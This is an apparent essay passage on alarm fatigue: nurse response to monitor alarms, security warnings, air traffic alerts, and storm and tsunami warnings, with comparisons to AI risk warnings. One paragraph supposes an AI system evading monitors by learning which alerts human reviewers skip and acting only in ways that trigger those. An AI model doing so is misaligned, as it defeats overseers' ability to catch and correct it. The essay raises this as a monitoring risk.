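The same group published a larger study in 2017. They filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on one ward for 551 hours, which gave them enough data to adjust for many of these factors. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and nurses took 10.4 minutes on average to respond, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference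 to response time. The better study therefore did not replicate the same researchers' earlier finding, which was the best-known evidence that recent exposure slows nurses down.

They suggest that exposure over a career may matter more than exposure over two hours. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 minutes for the rest, which fits this idea. But experienced nurses may also respond more slowly because they are better at judging which alarms can wait.

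The nurses responded faster to signs of real danger. They reached the room in 1.2 minutes when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. If an earlier alarm from the same child had needed treatment, they took 5.5 minutes instead of 10.7. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported that they answered the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average, but this figure is rough because there were only 50 such alarms. Nurses took nearly twice as long when family members were with the child. They may have been counting on a parent to call for help, which would be a case of the diffusion of responsibility described earlier.

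Staff in Swedish emergency departments show a similar difference in how they respond to high- and low-severity alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three hospitals. Staff typically took 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Responses to high-severity alarms slowed by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, while responses to low-severity alarms slowed by one second for about every five. Staff can confirm an alarm on a monitor without treating the patient, so these times may make the response look better than it was.

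A simulator experiment gives the clearest evidence that extra alarms make people respond worse, because the researchers controlled how many each person heard. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 30 nurses and nursing assistants to one of two versions of the same shift. One version had 18 alarms and the other had 11, because the researchers had removed seven that needed no action. The group with 18 alarms dealt with 69% of them, compared with 87% for the group with 11. The group with 18 also mishandled 9.5% of the alarms they dealt with, compared with 2.6%.

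The gap in response rates is less worrying than it looks, because people in the first group may have skipped only the useless alarms. Both versions contained the same eight alarms that needed action, and the first group dealt with about 12 of their 18 alarms on average, enough to include all eight. The gap in mistakes is harder to dismiss. Because everything happened in a single session, overload is a more likely cause than disbelief built up over months. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accept fewer reminders when more arrive per patient visit, which also suggests overload.

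### When people stop believing an alarm

Disbelief, habituation and overload can all produce the same slow response on a ward. Laboratory experiments can separate these causes better because the experimenter controls how often an alarm is right.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern psychologists call *probability matching*. The others tended to respond to every alarm or to none. In *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (2020), Fernandes, Miles and Lucena cite a similar finding that nurses respond to about 10% of alarms if they think 10% are reliable.

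Probability matching is a poor strategy when alarms all sound alike. Someone who answers a random tenth of them because a tenth are real will catch only about a tenth of the emergencies. If true alarms are rare, ignoring them all gives the most correct guesses, while answering them all avoids missing an emergency. Probability matching also doesn't account for how bad the emergency would be. If people treated AI warnings this way, they would respond to a warning of human extinction no more often than to an equally reliable warning of spam.

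Nurses use judgment in deciding which alarms to answer. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) reports on 5,451 alarms of the most serious class, recorded in the private rooms of ten newborns in a Dutch intensive-care unit. When no nurse was already in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of the alarms. The low rate may reflect nurses' judgment rather than severe alarm fatigue. In a questionnaire, most nurses at the unit said that the alarms were clinically relevant. They also said that they checked their handheld devices and considered the infant's history before deciding whether to go.

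Waiting was often sensible because the typical low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds and ended before anyone could have reached the room. The odds that a nurse came rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted, and nurses came faster for unstable infants. They seem to have believed the alarms and used other information to decide which ones needed a visit. But the researchers had defined a relevant alarm as one that brought a nurse into the room, so they could not tell from the film whether the nurses chose correctly.

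### When people stop noticing an alarm

Computer security offers better evidence on habituation. Using brain scans, Kirwan and colleagues found that the response to security warnings faded within one session, but they did not test whether people would still obey the warnings. Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues later tested this in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018).

The researchers first scanned volunteers' brains and tracked their eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell over the week but partly recovered between days. It fell less for warnings whose appearance changed. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller among those whose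 warnings kept changing in appearance.

A new design does not make a warning more accurate, so disbelief alone would not explain this difference. Fading attention affected what people did as well as what they looked at. Some people may have mistaken an unfamiliar design for a new kind of warning, and if so, belief also played a part.

Either habituation or disbelief can therefore weaken a response on its own. The nurses in Joshi and colleagues' study described a third possibility, in which people notice an alarm, believe it and decide it can wait.

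### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Software alerts air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Christopher Wickens, Stephen Rice and colleagues looked for a cry-wolf effect. They examined the recorded aircraft tracks around 495 alerts and found that 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%.

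Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no sign that the unanswered alerts included true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

This result counts against the claim that false alarms always dull the response. It may depend on two features of the job. Controllers can see the aircraft on a screen and judge the danger for themselves, so they don't have to rely on the alert alone. Also, more than half of the alerts were true, compared with only about one in nine rhythm alarms in Drew and colleagues' study. People may tolerate a moderate rate of false alarms and lose patience with a very high one, but the two jobs are too different for this comparison to show where that change happens.

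### How strong is the link to patient deaths?

The case that alarm fatigue is dangerous relies heavily on reports of deaths. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about medical alarms. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) cites 98 serious alarm-related events in the Commission's database between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal. It also cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 566 alarm-related deaths between 2005 and 2010.

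Hospitals often don't report such events, so the true numbers may be higher. But "alarm-related" covers much more than alarm fatigue. It can include a monitor set up wrongly or an alarm that nobody could hear from the corridor. Shah and Senapati cite an analysis of monitoring incidents that attributed about 47% of them to human errors such as flat batteries, badly connected leads and failures of communication. Nobody knows how many of the 80 deaths happened because staff had grown used to alarms.

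Drew and colleagues describe a patient at a prestigious American hospital whose monitor sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, and press reports in 2010 made the case widely known. This is what severe habituation would look like, but investigators who start from a death can't tell how often equally fatigued staff responded in time.

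Studies of larger groups have found little so far. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026), a survey of nurses in neonatal and paediatric intensive care, reports only weak correlations between alarm fatigue and the reasons nurses gave for missed care. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* notes that hospitals have tried many ways to remove non-actionable alarms, but that nobody knows whether removing them reduces alarm fatigue.

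Strong evidence that constant alarms harm patients is lacking partly because real emergencies are rare. Drew and colleagues recorded thousands of alarms for ventricular tachycardia in a month, but the life-threatening episodes came from six patients. A study would need a very large number of patients to detect that staff were responding too late to one emergency in twenty. The lack of strong evidence is therefore a poor reason to think that alarms are harmless.

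Researchers also disagree about what to measure. The review by Michels and colleagues found 27 different methods. Sixteen were questionnaires, and only six involved observing staff or measuring alarms directly. Some of the studies linked longer experience to more alarm fatigue and others to less. Questionnaires and timed responses could give opposite results, because a nurse may find alarms exhausting but still respond quickly to every serious one, or feel fine but no longer notice them.

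This stems from a disagreement about whether correctly ignoring a useless alarm counts as alarm fatigue. Under Michels and colleagues' working definition, a nurse who rightly stays with one patient while another's ten-second alarm runs out could count as fatigued. For anyone worried about catastrophe, the important question is whether the habit of ignoring alarms spreads to those that need action. The 2017 Philadelphia study and the Swedish data suggest that it mostly does not when staff can tell the alarms apart, but the higher error rate in the simulator and the unheard heart-rate alarms are evidence that it sometimes does.

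### What carries over to AI warnings

The hospital findings apply best to people who watch automated monitors of AI systems, such as the staff who review alerts about AI agents inside OpenAI. Like nurses, they have other work to do while software that constantly checks for rare dangers sends them a stream of alerts, so overload and habituation are both realistic risks. The hospital evidence suggests that they would keep responding quickly to the most serious alerts if each alert made clear how serious it was and which system it concerned.

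But people monitoring AI systems would have a difficulty that nurses do not. A nurse can safely learn that brief dips in oxygen usually pass, because a patient's oxygen level does not adapt to which alarms the nurse ignores. An AI system that was trying to escape notice might learn which alerts people tend to skip and take only actions that trigger those alerts, so rules of thumb that work well on a ward could become a weakness in AI monitoring.

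A newspaper reader may see a few AI warnings a month, while an intensive-care nurse may hear an alarm every few minutes. In Vance and colleagues' study, attention partly recovered after one night without warnings. Weeks between warnings should allow far more recovery, so simple habituation probably doesn't explain a weak public response to AI warnings. It is a more plausible explanation for people who follow AI news every day.

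Disbelief could carry over to AI warnings more easily, because probability matching (responding to warnings about as often as one thinks they are right) could occur even when warnings are rare. However, a nurse who enters a room finds out at once whether the alarm was false, and an air traffic controller can check the screen. Readers of AI warnings can't check them this way, so they must judge the warnings' reliability largely from what other people say.

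## What storm warnings show about false alarms and public action

Storm warnings are closer to AI warnings than bedside alarms are, because they go to ordinary people who must decide at home whether to act. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of tornado warnings in the United States over the previous five years were false alarms. Many forecasters fear that people who experience false alarms take less protective action the next time. Most older studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such effect, but some later tornado studies did.

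### Breznitz's cancelled shocks

Shlomo Breznitz, a stress researcher at the University of Haifa, introduced the idea of a cry-wolf effect to psychology through experiments he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers that they were about to receive a painful electric shock and then cancelled it, after which they feared the next threat less. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, each false alarm also made the warnings less credible.

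Breznitz wanted to know whether protective behaviour had to fall along with fear. In one version of his experiment, the warning had three stages, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first stage began, so the later stages prompted few others to act. He concluded that the timing of the decision might explain how fear and action were related, and in his next experiment he used instructions to control when people decided.

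In the laboratory, participants get information only from the experimenter and know when the threat is over. People waiting for a hurricane can also watch television, ask the neighbours and look at the sky, and they may never learn whether the forecaster was wrong.

### Hurricanes that turned away

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha in July and Fran about two months later. Both came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's team interviewed 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large shops. Of these residents, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*).

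Hurricane Fran was stronger than Bertha, so even more people might have left for Fran if Bertha had not been a false alarm. But few residents gave false alarms as a reason for staying. Interviewers asked whether they would leave for another hurricane, and 21% said no. Most of this group thought their home was safe or had to work, and only a few complained that officials had cried wolf. Four in five of those who said no had stayed for both storms, so the false alarms probably did not cause their reluctance.

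The residents had little faith in official advice. Between 6% and 8% named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel, a cable television station. Dow concluded that the false alarms played only a minor role in people's decisions. But the written version of her talk describes a significant loss of credibility for government officials, so trust may have fallen even though evacuation did not.

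A later study, *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd* (Dow and Cutter, 2000), followed the same people through more storms. It gives evacuation rates for 123 residents of Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach.

| Storm | Date | Maximum wind (mph) | Share who evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran | September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
| Bonnie | August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
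| Dennis | August to September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd | September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene | October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

All six storms missed the county. The evacuation rate mostly followed the strength of the wind, rather than falling over time as it should have if near misses wore people down. Bertha and Bonnie had the same maximum wind, and slightly more people left for Bonnie, which came two years and two near misses later. The evacuation rate was highest for Floyd.

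Irene may be an exception. It arrived a month after the evacuation for Floyd, when a 100-mile drive could take more than 15 hours. Fewer people left for Irene than for Dennis, which had weaker winds, perhaps because some residents were unwilling to repeat the experience. But both storms had weakened by the time they came ashore, and one comparison isn't enough to be sure.

These residents were also more willing to leave than most. They had volunteered for follow-up surveys, and 83% of them said they had left for Floyd, compared with 62% of Horry County residents in a random telephone survey. They also had to recall Bertha and Fran two years afterward. Of the 15 who explained why they had stayed during Floyd, four said the main reason was past experience, which could include false alarms.

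### Four studies of tornado warnings

A tornado warning gives people much less time than a hurricane forecast. It covers a specific area and period, and the official advice is to take shelter immediately. The National Weather Service counts the warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in that area during that period.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado deaths and injuries across parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. These estimates adjust for the frequency and strength of tornadoes and for how early the warnings came. Death counts are more reliable than survey answers, but they cannot show whether the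 victims had ignored a warning.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would respond to a future warning. The cry-wolf effect is supposed to work through this loss of trust, but the study measured only hypothetical responses.

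Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 households within weeks of 17 severe weather events, most of which had produced a tornado, and asked what each household had actually done. They compared the answers with the county's false alarm ratio for the three years up to the event. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to act. In their regression, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing. If 60% of households would otherwise have taken some protective action, 18% lower odds would reduce that to about 55%.

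The largest survey found no such pattern. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults online in 12 southeastern states in 2016. Neither the county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted on a warning. The margins of error in their two regressions allow for at most about a 6% drop in the odds of acting for each ten-point rise in the ratio, well below the 18% drop in the telephone survey.

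| Study | Place and sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | South Carolina coast, 271 residents | Reported evacuation for two storms | Rose from 42% to 60% after a false alarm |
| Dow and Cutter | Horry County, 123 residents | Reported evacuation for six storms | Mostly followed wind speed |
| Simmons and Sutter | United States, tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 | Deaths and injuries | Higher where false alarms were more common |
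| Ripberger and colleagues | United States, members of the public | Trust and intended response | Lower after false alarms and missed tornadoes |
| Trainor and colleagues | 17 US counties, 804 households | Reported action in a recent event | Lower where false alarms were more common |
| Lim and colleagues | 12 southeastern states, 4,162 adults | Reported action after a past alert | No clear link with the false alarm ratio |

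### Do people know how many alarms are false?

False alarms can presumably undermine belief only if people notice them, and most people seem not to. When Trainor and colleagues asked how frequent false alarms were, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% answered 1 or 2, although the false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. People in counties with higher ratios gave only slightly higher answers. In the southeastern survey, the average answer was 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the average county's actual ratio was about 87%, and people's answers were unrelated to their county's ratio.

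One reason is that nobody tells residents when a warning was false. They may hear the siren, shelter in the bathroom for twenty minutes and never find out whether a tornado touched down three miles away.

But the gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the survey questions were about how frequent false alarms were, while the official ratio is the share of warnings that were false. The average respondent in the southeastern survey lived in a county with about 12.6 tornado warnings in five years. If 87% were false, that makes about two false alarms a year, which someone could reasonably call infrequent. Lim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how frequent people thought false alarms were and how accurate they thought warnings were. If people had taken the frequency question to mean the share of warnings that were false, those who gave higher answers should have rated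 warnings as less accurate.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. About 41% of households in the telephone survey described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued, and a few accused forecasters of lying. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

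Residents may not see a warning as a false alarm even when it is officially recorded as one. Someone who saw a black sky and heard of damage in the next town may feel that the warning was right. Conversely, when a tornado hits part of the warned area, a family ten miles away may remember a false alarm.

### Why the studies disagree

The two large behavioural surveys contradict each other, and the one that found an effect has a design weakness. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people in only 17 counties, each after a single event, so each county's false alarm ratio was paired with just one storm. If the counties with high ratios happened to have weaker storms, their residents would have had less reason to shelter, whatever they thought of the warnings. The regression included no measure of the storm's strength. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and the researchers urge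 significant caution.

The southeastern survey has the opposite problem, because false alarms were common nearly everywhere. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. If belief in warnings falls mostly as the false alarm ratio rises from, say, 30% to 60%, a survey of places mostly above 70% would miss the drop. Respondents also had to remember what they had done, in some cases probably long afterwards.

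Other differences between regions can distort comparisons of their false alarms and deaths. The Southeast has many mobile homes, which offer little protection, and many brief, weak tornadoes, which are hard to forecast. A region could therefore have both more deaths and more false alarms without one causing the other. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for several such differences, but a regression cannot adjust for differences it does not include.

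Studies of perceived false alarms are also hard to interpret, because people's behaviour may affect their perception. In the southeastern survey, people who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly *more* likely to have taken protective action. This may be because someone who goes to the basement at every warning has more chances to notice that nothing happened. But Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study of students in Nebraska that found the opposite, and in the telephone survey, perception made no difference.

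Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, but they have some value. In 1998, 47 of the Horry County residents said their decision to leave for the next hurricane would depend on its severity. When a severe one came a year later, 85% of them left. In the southeastern survey, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow future warnings, but 44% said it would make them more critical of those warnings and 38% said they would second-guess them. The same person can agree with all three statements, so these answers are little help in predicting what anyone would do at the next warning.

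The reasons people gave for ignoring a warning are more informative. In the southeastern survey, 1,341 respondents said they did not believe the storm was a threat, and 868 said an earlier experience suggested they were not in danger. Only 459 said they did not believe the alert was accurate. Most of these people seem to have doubted that the storm would hurt them, and they could have done so while still trusting the forecaster. Some of the 868 may have been thinking of false alarms, and others may have come through a real storm unharmed.

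### How large is the effect?

For storms, the cry-wolf effect is probably real but modest. Hurricane evacuation did not collapse after repeated near misses, and the biggest tornado survey found no effect, so a large effect is unlikely. The evidence for some effect comes from deaths, trust and one survey of behaviour. Each has different flaws, so the same mistake is unlikely to explain all three. Even a modest effect could kill people. If Simmons and Sutter are right that false alarms cause the extra deaths, a typical difference in false alarms adds at least one death for every eight or nine that would have occurred anyway.

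Other influences seem to matter more than false alarms. In the telephone survey, the odds of acting were less than half as high for households without an emergency plan as for households with one. In the same regression, the false alarm ratio would have to be nearly 40 points higher to lower the odds as much. Cautious people are more likely to make a plan, so the plan itself may explain only part of the difference.

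Experiments can avoid some of these problems by giving people forecasts of known accuracy. In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published an experiment on winter weather warnings. As Lim and colleagues summarise it, more false alarms had only a moderate effect, and lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and the quality of people's decisions.

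A stated probability may help because it avoids the yes-or-no predictions that, according to the volcano paper, caused compliance to fall. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of ice, the road will probably stay dry, and people can decide for themselves whether a 30% chance justifies the cost of salting it.

### The cost of staying quiet

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before they warn, but they will then miss more storms. The National Weather Service moved in this direction after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011 and the agency found that residents had become complacent about sirens. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the false alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of fell from 75% to 58%. Forecasters missed many more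 tornadoes for a small reduction in false alarms, though the benefit depends on residents coming to trust warnings more, which may take longer.

Missed events also affect whether people believe forecasts. Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues tested both kinds of error in an online experiment published in 2023 and described in Nautilus. Participants received ten seasonal forecasts in a row and decided each time how many points to spend on protection against an extreme season. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons stopped trusting forecasts of safe conditions, and they spent more whether or not they were warned.

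In the experiment, false alarms and misses pushed people in opposite directions. The extra caution after misses has drawbacks, even if it may improve safety. Constant precaution is expensive, and people who no longer believe reassurance cannot tell when they can relax. Because participants risked only points, the experiment shows the direction of these effects better than their size in a real emergency.

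### A false alarm about a disaster nobody has seen

Unlike people on the South Carolina coast, who know from experience that hurricanes do damage, the residents of Carnation, Washington, have never had a dam failure. The town lies below a 200-foot dam, and if it broke, they would have an hour at most to leave or reach higher ground. In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system accidentally set off the sirens, and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. The siren blared for more than 40 minutes, and people jammed the roads trying to leave.

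Seven more false alarms followed in less than four years. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One resident, who in 2020 had expected to die, said she would now panic but wait to find out whether the alarm was real. But the director of the local senior centre said the false alarms had left her staff better prepared.

This looks like a much stronger cry-wolf effect than the tornado surveys found. Nautilus mentions no real trouble at the dam that set off any of the alarms, so residents had no near miss to suggest that the warnings had been partly right. Each alarm was also an unqualified claim that the dam had already failed. But the account rests on a few interviews and the mayor's observations, and nobody counted how many people sheltered elsewhere.

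A single false alarm produces a more mixed response. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared for the next alert. Many people had checked with neighbours or looked online before deciding what to do. Researchers call this *milling*, and because of it, a warning's effect depends partly on what other people seem to believe.

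### Where AI warnings differ from storm warnings

Like the Carnation siren, warnings of an AI catastrophe concern an event nobody has lived through. A coastal resident who has seen a hurricane tear off a roof can doubt a particular forecast without doubting that hurricanes are dangerous, but a reader who loses faith in AI warnings may come to doubt the whole danger.

Storm warnings also end quickly. A tornado warning states when it expires, and a hurricane arrives or turns away within days. Most prominent AI warnings have no such date, so they seldom become clear false alarms the way a cancelled shock does. This may slow the loss of belief, but it also prevents warners from earning trust by being right. Readers also don't get the relief and gratitude that the southeastern residents reported when no tornado followed a warning, which may partly explain why those residents kept listening.

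Hurricane forecasters can prepare people before the summer and leave them alone in winter, so attention has time to recover. AI risk has no season, so warnings come all year, whenever a company releases a model or a researcher resigns. If they continue without a break, public attention may fade more than the storm studies suggest.

Above all, people under a tornado warning know what to do. They can go to the basement, and if the warning was false they have lost half an hour. Most AI warnings come with no comparable action for the public, and the actions a developer or government could take, such as stopping a training run, can be very costly and are still disputed. Researchers can count how many people took shelter or evacuated after a storm warning, but they have no agreed action to count after an AI warning.

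## What tsunami warnings show about real events that did little harm

A correct warning can still lead people to ignore the next one. If people fear a five-metre tsunami and the sea rises by only half a metre, they have lived through a real tsunami that did them no harm. The closest AI equivalent is an incident like the one at Hugging Face. North-eastern Japan had several small tsunamis in the years before 11 March 2011, when a huge one left about 18,500 people dead or missing. Researchers then asked thousands of survivors what they had expected and why.

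### The major warning of February 2010

The Japan Meteorological Agency issues three levels of tsunami alert. In 2010, an advisory meant waves of about half a metre, a warning meant one or two metres, and a major warning meant three metres or more. On the morning of 28 February that year, the day after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile, the agency issued a major warning for the north-east coast. It was only the fourth major warning since 1952, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010).

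The first waves reached Iwate, a prefecture on that coast, just after two in the afternoon and measured 10 to 30 centimetres. The largest arrived three to four hours later, reaching 1.2 metres in the port of Kuji and 0.4 to 0.7 metres in three others. The Japan Times' *Signs of tsunami complacency* (2010) reports that authorities across Japan had ordered about 522,000 people to evacuate. Nobody died, but the waves badly damaged fish and shellfish farms.

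Estimates of how many people obeyed differ widely. In Iwate Prefecture's *2010年チリ地震津波における避難行動に関するアンケート* (2010), a survey of 2,635 residents in areas under evacuation orders or advice, 61% said they had left. But a newspaper count cited in PreventionWeb's *Japan* found that only about 7,000 of 82,291 people, or 9%, had relocated by four o'clock. If the newspaper counted only people in official shelters, that would explain much of the gap. Only 35% of the evacuees in the survey had gone to an official shelter, and a third of all evacuees were on their way home by three. These figures would put about 14% of residents in shelters in mid-afternoon. Cautious households may also have been more likely to return the form, which would inflate the survey's figure. Kanai and Katada (2011), who ran their own survey, concluded that few residents had evacuated.

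Most of those who went home early did so before the largest wave arrived. The most common reason people gave for returning, at 39%, was that the first wave had been lower than expected. Cold and tiredness came next, at 33%.

Most people who stayed at home did not think the agency was exaggerating. Of the 551 who saw no need to leave, 47% said the main reason was that their house stood on high ground, 25% named sea walls or similar defences, and only 4% said the warning was exaggerated.

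### What people heard on 11 March 2011

*Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities* (Ando, Ishida and colleagues, 2013) counts 15 tsunami warnings or lesser alerts in Japan in the four years before the magnitude 9.0 earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. Many of them were followed by small or negligible waves. The last was an advisory on 9 March, when a magnitude 7.3 earthquake off the same coast caused waves of about half a metre.

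The agency issued a major warning within three minutes, but its height forecasts were far too low. They rose as better data came in.

| Time of forecast | Iwate | Miyagi | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:50 pm | 3 m | 6 m | 3 m |
| 3:14 pm | 6 m | Over 10 m | 6 m |
| 3:31 pm | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m |

The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) explains the error. To warn people within three minutes, the agency estimated an earthquake's size from shaking that repeats every five seconds or less. Above about magnitude 8, extra size shows up mainly in slower shaking, so the fast method put this earthquake at 7.9. A slower method would normally have corrected the figure after 15 minutes, but the shaking had exceeded the range of most of the instruments it relied on. The agency could not upgrade its warning until a buoy ten kilometres offshore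 recorded a sudden rise in sea level.

By then many people could no longer receive the agency's warnings because the earthquake had cut the electricity. Ando and colleagues interviewed 150 survivors, 42% of whom had received no warning. Waves of 10 to 20 metres hit most of their towns between about 3:20 and 3:35, so the forecast of over 10 metres for Iwate arrived at roughly the same time as the water. The agency had also announced the first waves its gauges recorded, including one of 0.2 metres, and these reports may have persuaded some people that this tsunami would be small too.

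### Who left, and why others stayed

The largest survey is the Cabinet Office's *東日本大震災時の地震・津波避難に関する住民アンケート調査* (2012), which covers 11,400 people from 27 towns and cities that the tsunami partly flooded. Of those who answered the question, 79% had evacuated by the evening of the earthquake, 6% had wanted to but could not, and 14% had stayed. About a third of the evacuees left within ten minutes of the shaking. When asked what made them leave, 46% named the strength of the shaking and 28% named the major tsunami warning.

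Those who stayed could give several reasons:

| Reason for staying | Share of 1,267 people |
|---|---|
| Already on high ground or far from the water | 46% |
| No large tsunami had come after past earthquakes | 22% |
| Did not know about the major warning | 17% |
| No tsunami here would be high enough to cross the sea wall | 14% |
| Past major warnings had brought only small waves | 13% |
| The forecast height was low | 3% |

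The reason closest to alarm fatigue was that past major warnings had been followed by little harm. The 13% who gave it were about 170 people, or fewer than 2% of everyone who said whether they had evacuated, which is a small share for a disaster that people often cite as a lesson in complacency.

But these surveys leave out the people who died, and anyone who stayed by the harbour because past tsunamis had been small was probably among them. The forecasting company Weathernews (2015) tried to include the dead by asking users of its apps and website about people who had died as well as those who had survived. On average, survivors had taken 19 minutes to leave and those who died had taken 21. The difference is small, and the figure for the dead is second-hand.

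### Small waves, low forecasts and sea walls

People may have responded slowly because earlier waves had been small, because a small one was forecast, or because they trusted a wall to stop it. Only the first of these explanations is about repeated warnings.

Ando and colleagues interviewed 150 people, 52 of whom explained why they had expected the tsunami to be small or to have little effect on them, giving up to two reasons each. Half of the 52 cited the 1960 tsunami from Chile, 42% cited repeated earlier warnings, and 33% cited nearby breakwaters. Only 8% mentioned the warning they had just received. The sample was not random, and the researchers sorted what people said in free conversation into categories afterwards.

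The answers about 1960 are odd because that tsunami killed 110 people on this coast. Some interviewees remembered the sea rising slowly, like water filling a swimming pool. The lesson people take from an event seems to depend on what they saw of it, so a tsunami that killed people in one town could reassure people in another.

Few people in either survey blamed the low forecast, but Akira Nagai, who headed the agency's earthquake and tsunami observations, admitted that it "led to a slow evacuation" (quoted in Cyranoski, *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates*). Both could be true, because a low forecast may delay people who eventually leave, and a table of reasons for staying would not include them. It may also lead people to stay by making a seawall look high enough.

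*Effect of seawalls on tsunami evacuation departure* (2018) tests this last idea with a survey of survivors in Iwate and Miyagi. The researchers compared the height of the local wall with the forecast, which changed over time. A five-metre wall in Iwate, for example, was higher than the forecast at 2:50 but lower than the one at 3:14. When the local wall was higher than the current forecast, people were 30% less likely to evacuate promptly. So the low forecast and the wall together discouraged prompt evacuation, and either might have done less harm alone.

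Earlier small waves are the reason people gave most often, but I would not conclude that they caused the most deaths. Everyone who heard the first warning got the mistaken forecast, including people with no memory of earlier tsunamis. When Ando and colleagues asked some interviewees what they would have done if the first warning had been for a tsunami of 10 to 15 metres, 30 said they would have left at once. People tend to flatter themselves in hindsight, but these answers suggest that many could still have responded to a warning that sounded different from the usual ones.

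### Why Japan stopped giving early heights for the largest earthquakes

In March 2013 the agency changed its warnings. If its first estimate of an earthquake's size might be too low, it now assumes the largest earthquake expected in that area and describes the waves as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving a height. The bulletin can add that a tsunami as large as the one in 2011 is coming. The agency gives heights in metres after about 15 minutes, once it has better measurements.

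The agency chose to make its first forecast high because people may never receive a correction if the power fails. A forecast in words instead of metres also gives people no figure to compare with the height of their sea wall. When the agency does give heights, it now uses five classes instead of eight and reports the top of each class, so a forecast of between three and five metres becomes "5 m".

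It also stopped publishing the heights of small waves while a major warning is in force. It now describes any wave of a metre or less as "currently observing", so people still learn that the tsunami has arrived but don't see a figure like 0.2 metres that might lead them to go home.

These changes address low forecasts and misplaced trust in seawalls. They don't address people's memories of warnings that were followed by small waves, and they may add to that problem, since forecasts that start from the worst case will more often be too high. Starting from the worst case still seems right when the first message may be the only one people receive, because those who evacuate for a small wave lose only an afternoon.

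### The Pacific warnings of July 2025

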